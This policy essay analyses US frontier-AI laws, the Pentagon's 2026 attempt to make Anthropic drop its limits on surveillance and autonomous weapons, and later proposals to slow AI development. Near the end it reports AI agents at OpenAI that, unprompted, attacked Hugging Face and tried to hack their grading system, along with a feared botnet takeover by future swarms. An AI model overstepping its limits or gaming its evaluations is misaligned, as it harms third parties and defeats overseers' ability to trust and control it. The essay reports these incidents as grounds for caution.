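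SB 53, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, places its main duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law does not ban releases. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

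The version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) passed in June was closer to SB 1047. The amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is closer to SB 53 but adds a rule that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the Act describes no procedure for rejecting one, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing.

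| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models that pass the threshold and cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
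| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have based some penalties on a percentage of a model's computing cost, but only for violations that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, these penalties could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it.

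### Where a company's policy becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make the developer's promises in that framework a legal duty, and California's attorney general can sue a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the law only required companies to write and publish a framework, a company could ignore its own document without breaking the law. New York's amended Act also uses the words "comply with".

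Suppose a company's framework says that it will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until outside experts have spent 50 hours trying to defeat the safeguards, but the company releases the model after 20. If the framework is purely voluntary, staff and customers can complain or leave. Under SB 53, the state can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though the company, not the legislature, chose the 50-hour requirement.

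The company can still change the figure without anyone's permission, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise therefore has reason to withdraw it before breaking it.

Making frameworks binding gives companies a reason to promise less. A policy that says the company "would strongly consider pausing", as Anthropic's now does, is much harder to violate than one that says it will pause. Anthropic gave other reasons for loosening its policy, but every large developer's lawyers can see that looser wording carries less legal risk. A company could also file a modest framework and put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable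 and made in good faith, and that would cover statements in the voluntary policy too.

SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring a developer's protocol to be good enough that following it would amount to reasonable care. A court could therefore have found that a company followed its protocol fully and still broke the law.

New York legislators have since proposed to move in that direction. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) concerns outside verifiers, whom a developer would hire to check that it complies with its framework. The bill would also have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. It was introduced in May and was still in committee in June. If it passed, a developer could no longer avoid a duty by rewriting its framework to fall below the minimum.

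### Why opposition to these laws reveals so little

All of these laws compel restraint or move towards compelling it, so both the libertarian and the accelerationist objections apply to them. A vote against SB 1047 could therefore rest on either objection. It could also rest on neither, since Newsom and Hochul each resisted a strict bill and then signed a milder one.

Accelerationists who object to restraints on AI development have little reason to oppose SB 53 if a company's framework contains no pauses. The company must describe its thresholds and report its accidents, which takes some staff time, but it can train and release models as fast as before. Their objection is much stronger against SB 1047, under which the state could have kept a finished model off the market.

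A libertarian may rank the two laws differently. A strict follower of Rothbard would reject both, because on his view a developer that has not invaded anyone's person or property should not be penalized for failing to publish a document. He could accept only something like the ban on misleading statements, and only where a company had deceived people into paying it. But Nozick allowed a society to prohibit some risky acts, and SB 1047's ban was at least aimed at models that put others in unreasonable danger. SB 53 compels every large developer to publish, even one whose models endanger nobody. A defender of SB 53 could answer that nobody can tell which models are dangerous without the information developers must publish, and that writing a report is a far smaller imposition than shelving a model.

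### The same content without the mandate

We can separate libertarian and accelerationist critics by imagining SB 53 without its penalty. Companies would then publish frameworks, follow them and report incidents voluntarily.

Thierer should accept companies voluntarily publishing their tests and disclosing accidents, since this is almost exactly what he recommends in place of top-down rules. He might think a particular threshold was foolish, but he objects to the law because it makes these practices mandatory.

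Andreessen would be harder to satisfy because, taken at his word, he would still object to any threshold that halts work. He would have much less reason to object to the incident reports, which don't delay work and might help other developers avoid the same mistake.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is the most difficult of the three to classify because he made several complaints at once. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported his view that state laws create a "patchwork" that would stifle innovation and that the United States could lose a race with China as a result. The patchwork complaint would not apply to voluntary policies, which create no legal patchwork. The worry about China would still apply if those policies slowed American companies down. Neither complaint implies that compulsion is wrong in itself, since a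 single national law would also end the patchwork and the worry about China is prudential.

### From framework to statute

Sacks's best-known complaint is about regulatory capture, and it can lead a critic of coercion to attack a policy that coerces nobody. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A leading company writes limits for itself, at a level it can afford.
2. Its rivals adopt similar limits, and people begin to call them best practice.
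3. Legislators require everyone to do what the leaders already do.
4. The company that wrote the limits has little to change, while its competitors have to spend money catching up.
5. The voluntary policy was therefore an early stage of a law that favours its author, and anyone who opposes the law should oppose the policy too.

The main instance came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published an essay on why he was both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks responded by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". According to Nolan, Sacks said this approach was stifling innovation and startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. Amodei published a long statement rebutting what he called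 inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", though his firm owns a stake in it.

The third step of the argument is true. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, and New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. SB 1047 tied the law to industry practice even more directly. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether the developer's protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models. If the leading company had tightened its policy, it could have raised the legal standard for its rivals without a new vote.

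The wording has kept spreading. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York then adopted much of it. *The Frontier Act*, a federal proposal from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a critical safety incident in nearly the same terms, but is stricter in counting unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. Krishnan was right that a law in one state could shape rules for the whole country, but Newsom had said so openly rather than trying to sneak it through.

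### Does the author of the rules gain?

The fourth step is weaker. Sacks was worried about startups, but SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as does its civil penalty for breaking the rules on frameworks and incidents. A startup that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short report, disclose serious incidents and respect the whistleblower protections. Most startups build on models that someone else trained and would have no duties under the law, so supporting it would have been a poor way for Anthropic to keep small companies out.

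It might still gain an advantage over its large rivals, particularly any with weaker policies. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, so the law added little to their costs, and a $1 million penalty would hardly affect them. A stricter future version could affect them more, and someone who believes in regulatory capture could argue that the mild law is meant to prepare for it, citing New York's bill on minimum standards.

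The pattern of support for SB 53 doesn't fit a cartel of incumbents very well either. Nolan reports that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back the bill. If it protected established companies from newcomers, the others should have wanted it too. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. None of them is an AI developer. Anthropic may still have had influence, since a company can help a bill pass without being its official source, but the main credit in the public record goes to advocacy groups.

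In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the broader claim that AI companies warn of disaster for profit. He first cites people who have nothing to gain from such warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent at 10 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the following year and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause. Someone hoping to profit from regulatory capture would be unlikely to take that risk.

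Alexander also points out that Amodei's warnings began years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the claim that they were a plan to protect it from competition. In October 2013, Amodei was debating how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. He had no job in technology then, and OpenAI had not been founded. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an adviser who outlined a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body.

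This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, and it should settle the charge that he invented the fear, but it does less to answer the charge about the laws. A sincere person can still favour rules that suit his company, and believing in them may make that easier. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted bars closed on Sunday to save people's souls and the smugglers who supported the same law because it helped their trade. One company can have both motives. Whether a law favours its supporters depends on its terms, and the terms of SB 53 do little for Anthropic.

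### Lobbying for a law and keeping a promise

The fifth step would not follow even if the capture story were entirely right. Anthropic has both limited itself and asked legislators to limit others, and a critic of coercion can object to the second without objecting to the first. Such a critic would be content if Anthropic kept its policy but stopped lobbying. Sacks's charge was reportedly about a strategy to advance regulation, which suggests that he might be content with that too, although he would presumably still dislike the frightening essays.

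Libertarians who object to voluntary limits because a legislature may copy them would have to object to every good practice that could become law, which would mean giving up their main alternative to regulation. Some carmakers offered seat belts years before governments required them, and someone who opposed compulsory seat belts would have had no reason to want those companies to stop.

Refusing to adopt voluntary frameworks could also backfire. California's legislature cited the companies' frameworks, but it justified the mandate by finding that some developers were not reporting consistently or sufficiently. Better voluntary practice might have removed that reason. Suppose that without frameworks there is a 30 per cent chance of a strict law that costs developers 10 units and a 20 per cent chance of a mild one that costs 1. The expected cost is 3.2. If frameworks lower the chance of the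 strict law to 10 per cent and raise the chance of the mild one to 70, the chance of some law rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the expected cost falls to 1.7. These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour the critic. But even for someone whose only aim is less regulation, a framework is not bad merely because it makes a law more likely.

### When one government stops another

Opponents of state AI laws have also asked Congress to override, or preempt, them. In 2025 the Trump administration supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Nolan reports that Anthropic repeatedly opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

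The 2026 proposals combined a bar on state AI laws with new federal duties. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a tougher Senate draft in September that would override state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress does not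 appear to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026, and Amodei was still asking it in November for a law on the most capable models.

A federal ban on state AI laws that adds no federal rules should please a strict libertarian. Nozick holds that rights belong to individuals, so Congress would not violate any right of California's by stopping it from regulating. The ban would restrict state officials and free developers from the rules those officials impose. California's SB 53 already does the same to local governments, since it overrides any rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that the state's cities and counties have made since the start of 2025. Anyone who opposes federal preemption because they think decisions should be local should also dislike that clause.

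Libertarians who argue from consequences have more reason to hesitate over a federal bar on state AI laws. States can make different mistakes and learn from one another, while a federal mistake applies nationwide. A company can also leave a badly governed state, but New York's Act covers any frontier model deployed there, so a developer would have to give up its New York customers to escape it. Once Congress has taken over AI regulation, a later Congress could also replace the bar with rules much stricter than SB 53.

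The effects of preemption also depend on which state laws it removes. Libertarians who oppose licensing usually offer liability in its place, and most American liability law is state law. Preemption broad enough to stop an injured person from suing a developer would reduce the state's demands on the company by leaving the victim's rights unenforced, which neither Rothbard nor Nozick could accept. The House draft's phrase about laws targeting AI development might not cover ordinary injury claims, but courts would have to decide which claims it did cover.

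When preemption comes with new federal duties, a critic of coercion has to compare what developers must do before and after. The Senate draft would remove state laws that mostly require a company to publish its own policy and follow it, and would let the federal government block a model's release. That is more compulsion, even though fewer governments would be involved. An accelerationist should also dislike the change, because blocking a model delays it. The Senate draft would fully answer only the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, so a critic of those laws who still opposes the draft must have had some other objection to them.

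## The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits

State laws such as SB 53 require a developer to keep the limits it has written for itself. In February 2026, the federal government tried to make Anthropic remove two of its limits. Only the anti-coercion objection gives a reason to oppose forcing a developer to do this.

### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. These limits existed only in the contract.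 Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what users ask it.

At first the Pentagon didn't object to Anthropic's limits. After 18 months of vetting, it cleared the company for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right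 about surveillance, the Pentagon could obey the law and still do what worried him. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

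Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while they phased it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

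OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to the Associated Press report *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* notes that OpenAI's chief executive said the Pentagon had agreed to prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had held out on the same two issues.

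### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth made the designation formal in two letters dated 3 March, each under a different law, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, and did so on 9 March.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under a 2010 law, and the announcements by Trump and Hegseth | The designation under a 2018 law |
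| Interim ruling | Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | The appeals court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after the two public announcements. The memorandum warned of hidden backdoors, but by August nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

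Officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage by Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the White House and Anthropic were discussing how they might collaborate on Mythos.

The appeals court took a different view under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is more plausible than the one about backdoors. Anthropic can't alter a model it has already delivered, but it could train the next one to refuse surveillance work whatever the contract said, and a company that calls its limits essential to its purpose might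 be tempted to do so. On the other hand, the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and if Anthropic had meant to cheat, it could have signed the clause instead of losing the contract by saying openly what it would not agree to.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

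As of early December, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude from its own systems and excluding it from defence work. But its attempt to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the government, and from contractors' unrelated business, has so far failed in court.

### Refusing to buy and punishing the seller

Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. A libertarian should agree, since a right to sell on your own terms is worth little if buyers have no right to refuse. The measures the government took or threatened differ a good deal in how far they can be defended as a refusal to buy.

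| Measure | Whose choices it restricts | Refusal to buy or coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's contract | The Pentagon's | Refusal to buy |
| Keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon | Contractors', in what they sell to the Pentagon | Mostly refusal to buy |
| Telling every federal agency to stop using Claude | The government's | Refusal to buy in form, though Lin found a motive to punish |
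| Forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic | Contractors', in all their work | Coercion |
| Ordering Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits | Anthropic's | Coercion |

A homeowner can reasonably tell a builder not to use a certain brand of pipe in her house. Hegseth's announcement was more like telling the builder not to use that pipe in anyone's house. The agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least ten times as much.

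On Rothbard's rules, a private homeowner could make even the second demand, because the builder is free to turn down the job. Libertarians therefore have to explain why the same demand is coercive when the Pentagon makes it. The best answer is that the Pentagon isn't an ordinary customer. It spends money that taxpayers had to hand over, it has no real competitor as a buyer of American weapons, and it belongs to a government that can prosecute people who displease it. Trump's post mentioned criminal consequences, which no homeowner can threaten. Lin made a similar distinction when she held that the government had used its sovereign power and not just its power as a party to a contract.

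This also settles the difficulty about baselines that arises whenever a government tells a company to change its policy or lose a contract. Anthropic had no right to the Pentagon's future business, so on a moral baseline the threat to withdraw it was only hard bargaining. But Anthropic did have a right to deal with other willing companies, and could normally have expected to, so the Pentagon's warning that it would cut Anthropic off from them was a threat on both of Nozick's baselines.

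The attempt to remove the limits failed, and the designation did not require Anthropic to change anything. The government's lawyers even argued that the company would have remained a risk if it had signed, because it might still have altered Claude in secret. If so, the designation was a poor way to get Anthropic to sign, but the ultimatum of 24 February was plainly meant to do so. The appeals court sided with the Pentagon, and in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), it cited a refusal by Anthropic in the negotiations as the impetus for Hegseth's determination. The ultimatum was therefore an attempt to force Anthropic to remove its limits, whichever court is right about the designation.

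### What free-market writers defended

Several prominent opponents of AI regulation took Anthropic's side. While the measures were still only a threat, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the threat an overstep by the executive branch. She also thought blacklisting Anthropic would show the rest of the industry how far officials would go to control what a company's products do. Foreign governments might then make their own demands and threaten to blacklist companies that refused.

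R Street, where Thierer works, based its argument mainly on contract and property rights. It said companies invest in frontier AI only if they can assume "that contracts will be honored and that assets will not be expropriated". The Pentagon had said publicly that it didn't intend to cross either of Anthropic's lines, so the dispute was over whether to put that in a binding contract. R Street thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to want this. It argued that the government could have declined to renew the contract, and that by going further it had taught companies to spend money on winning over politicians and shown them that "safety constraints on AI usage are negotiable under sufficient pressure".

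R Street also argued that two of the positions taken that week could not both be true. The Defense Production Act threat treated Claude as indispensable to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. This slightly overstates the conflict, because a hospital can depend on a supplier that it has good reason to distrust. But a hospital in that position would look for another supplier rather than threaten to make the distrusted one supply more, on fewer conditions.

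Dean Ball is a harder critic for the administration to dismiss because he was the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan, according to his introduction on EconTalk (2026). In an interview summarised by TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), he said that threatening a company's existence over a contract dispute is "not how America should work". Ball would have the state supervise frontier developers somewhat as it supervises banks, and he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power in an emergency. But he objects to using such powers as leverage in a negotiation.

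Ball and Cato both signed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Cato's co-signatories included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which both campaign for free speech. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) also supported Anthropic. The docket lists one brief for the government, by a fellow of the America First Policy Institute.

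A critic can rely on property, contract or speech, and each protects something different. Lin's constitutional ruling was partly about speech. If Anthropic had refused the clause in private and criticised no one, and Hegseth had imposed the same measures, its speech claim would have been much weaker, though it could still have argued that he had exceeded the law and skipped the required procedure. A libertarian who believes in a property right to sell on your own terms would object just as strongly in that case. Contract protects only terms that the buyer has already accepted, so it does not help a seller who is still negotiating. Of the three, only the property argument directly covers a developer's freedom to set limits.

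These reactions are good evidence that Cato and R Street mean what they say about coercion, because both still objected to state pressure when the state was pressing for fewer limits. The evidence would be stronger if they had disliked the limits, but libertarians have long opposed mass surveillance, and R Street wrote that Anthropic's two lines "were not radical positions".

A less appealing limit would be a stricter test of the objection to coercion. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. If the company had insisted on the refusals, many people would have thought it foolish, and the refusals could have slowed useful work on disease. Even then, someone who objects to coercion should say that the government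 may switch suppliers but may not blacklist the company until it gives in.

### The case for the Pentagon

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, made what Rob Wiblin (2026) considers the strongest version of the democratic argument. Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of frontier AI, disagrees with it. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. His best point is that even a term as innocent as a ban on targeting civilians is vague, because someone has to judge who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a supplier's contract includes that ban, the supplier gets a say in those judgements, which most people would expect a government to make.

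Anthropic's terms had the same difficulty, since nobody has settled how many Americans' records an agency can analyse before its work becomes mass surveillance. Michael also said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If he described the meeting accurately, a commander would understandably dislike the arrangement. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, but an exception granted by telephone would be enough to support Luckey's point.

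In his essay *Clawed*, Ball concedes that terms like these may be unwise in a defence contract. Wiblin likewise thinks the practical worry could be a reasonable ground for the Pentagon to end the contract and buy elsewhere.

Luckey's argument supports only that remedy. A limit in a contract binds the military only if the military signs, so elected leaders can keep control by not signing. They don't need the power to damage a company that offered terms they disliked. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome some contractual limits as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use the tools however it wants. Luckey could fairly reply that leaders get their authority from elections, not polls. But elected leaders also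 made the laws that limit a defence secretary, and Lin found that Hegseth had broken one.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued from power. Wiblin reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Amodei has publicly compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons.
2. If he is right, a company that builds powerful AI is building a base of power that could rival the American military.
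3. No government will tolerate such a rival.
4. Anthropic therefore had to accept a subordinate position, or the government would try to destroy it.

Wiblin's main reply is that predicting what governments will do doesn't show that they are right to do it. A gang may well break the windows of a shopkeeper who refuses to pay, and we can call him imprudent without thinking that the gang is entitled to the money.

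But the second and third steps can support a stronger conclusion than a prediction. Even Nozick's minimal state has something close to a monopoly on force. If a private company held power comparable to an army's, most libertarians would want some public authority over it, just as they would if the company had built a bomb. On this view, Anthropic can't say that its product is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and also expect the freedom of an ordinary software company.

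But that argument applies to every frontier developer, including those that accept all of the Pentagon's terms. Wiblin points out that a government worried about private power would have made rules for the whole industry, whereas this one singled out one company while doing business with its rivals. Removing the two limits would not have reduced Anthropic's power, but would have let the executive branch use more of it. Someone who accepts Thompson's premises has a good reason to support a general law on powerful AI, which would probably include limits on developers, but no particular reason to remove the limits Anthropic already had.

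### The charge of hypocrisy

Andreessen instead criticised Anthropic's defenders, writing on Twitter that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was "now opposed to government control of AI". Wiblin, whose own record fits this description, answered that this treats several questions as one, because people care about what a government does with its control as well as whether it has any. He gave the example of a fire chief with a legal power to close streets for public safety. If the chief starts closing streets at random and demanding bribes to let people through, someone who supported the power can condemn this use of it without being a hypocrite.

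The reply is right, and a comparison with SB 53 shows how much the phrase "government control" leaves out.

| | SB 53 | The Pentagon's ultimatum |
|---|---|---|
| What the state demands | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Drop two limits on use |
| Who has to comply | Every developer above a fixed size | One company |
| How the state made the demand | A statute, after public debate | A private meeting, with a deadline three days later |
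| Penalty for refusing | At most $1 million per violation, through the courts | A commercial blacklist that could cost billions |

Someone could support everything in the first column and reject everything in the second for any of four reasons. That would be contradictory only for a person who had said the state should control AI however it likes, and supporters of AI laws rarely say that.

A better argument, close to Andreessen's, is that officials don't always use a power for the purpose legislators had in mind. Wiblin's reply does less to answer this one. Congress passed the 2010 law out of concern about attacks on military computer systems, and Hegseth used it on an American company that would not change a contract. People who want Washington to have the power to block unsafe models should expect officials like Hegseth to hold that power sometimes. Such an official could delay a company's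 next model until it dropped a limit he disliked, without mentioning the limit in his reasons. This is a prediction about how officials will behave rather than a charge of hypocrisy, and the Pentagon dispute makes it more credible.

Supporters of AI laws can answer that they would write narrow powers with proper safeguards, but the 2010 law already had some. The secretary had to consult officials, put his reasons in writing, find that no milder measure would do and notify Congress. The government later conceded that it had made procedural errors. In California, Lin suspended the measures within a month of the first announcements, but a different court in Washington let the second designation stand. Safeguards, including court review, helped, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on them.

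President Trump is the clearest example of someone who opposed AI regulation and then accepted this compulsion, but his positions are consistent if he wants Washington to prevail over both California and Anthropic. In 2025 he tried to override state AI laws, and in February 2026 he promised to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply. Someone who opposed state AI laws because governments should leave developers alone could not consistently have made that promise. Trump doesn't make that objection to coercion. His post appeals to his authority as commander-in-chief and says "WE will decide the fate of our Country".

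The charge is weaker against others. In his remark, Andreessen accused his opponents of changing sides but didn't say that the Pentagon was right, and someone who disliked all government control could have written it. Luckey and Thompson defended or explained the government's position, but the arguments Wiblin reports from them don't appeal to a general freedom from regulation, which supporting the Pentagon would contradict. Cato and R Street opposed the compulsion. According to Wiblin, so did conservative technology experts who mostly agree with the administration's approach to AI.

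### Limits on use and limits on development

Anthropic's two limits restricted what a customer could do with Claude. They didn't stop or delay the training of any model, and the company had built a special version of Claude for national security work. An accelerationist who cares about how fast AI advances therefore had little reason to care about the limits, and may even have had a reason to oppose the Pentagon. A company that loses billions of dollars in revenue has less to spend on its next model, and R Street warned that the government's conduct would discourage investment in the whole industry. An accelerationist could defend Anthropic on these grounds whether or not he objected to coercion.

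Luckey's argument has force because limits on use also affect someone other than the developer. A ban on autonomous killing restricts how the military may fight with a tool it has paid for. When a developer postpones its next model, the military can still use the models it has as it likes.

An order to speed up AI development would be a harder case than the Pentagon's ultimatum, which didn't make anyone choose between opposing government coercion and getting powerful AI sooner. Suppose the government had used the Defense Production Act in November to make Anthropic start its delayed pretraining immediately, because it feared falling behind China. A strict libertarian would object exactly as before. R Street's article relies more on consequences, including the race with China, so its argument would be less decisive. The order would still frighten investors, but it might also bring a powerful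 American model sooner. Anyone who believes that every delay causes deaths would have a strong reason to support the order.

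## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

The Pentagon wanted to remove limits on how a customer could use Claude. In September 2026, the argument shifted to how fast companies should build such models, and the people who wanted to go slower were running those companies.

### From the first essay to the training delay

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He thought AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has said Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its systems.

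An incident at OpenAI had also alarmed Amodei. Without being asked, a swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and tried to hack the system that was grading their work. They did little damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

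He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has.
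2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX quickly backed the essay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, thought the proposal dubious, and his title suggests he expected it to fail by design. In their letter to Washington, the AI insiders also pressed for a slowdown.

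Part 2 followed on 30 November, with the five principles for a law and the news that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei still opposed a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase.

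### Alone, together or by law

These proposals include three ways to slow development. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did with its pretraining. Several companies can agree to slow down, as OpenAI's leaders suggested. Or a legislature can limit the pace of development by law.

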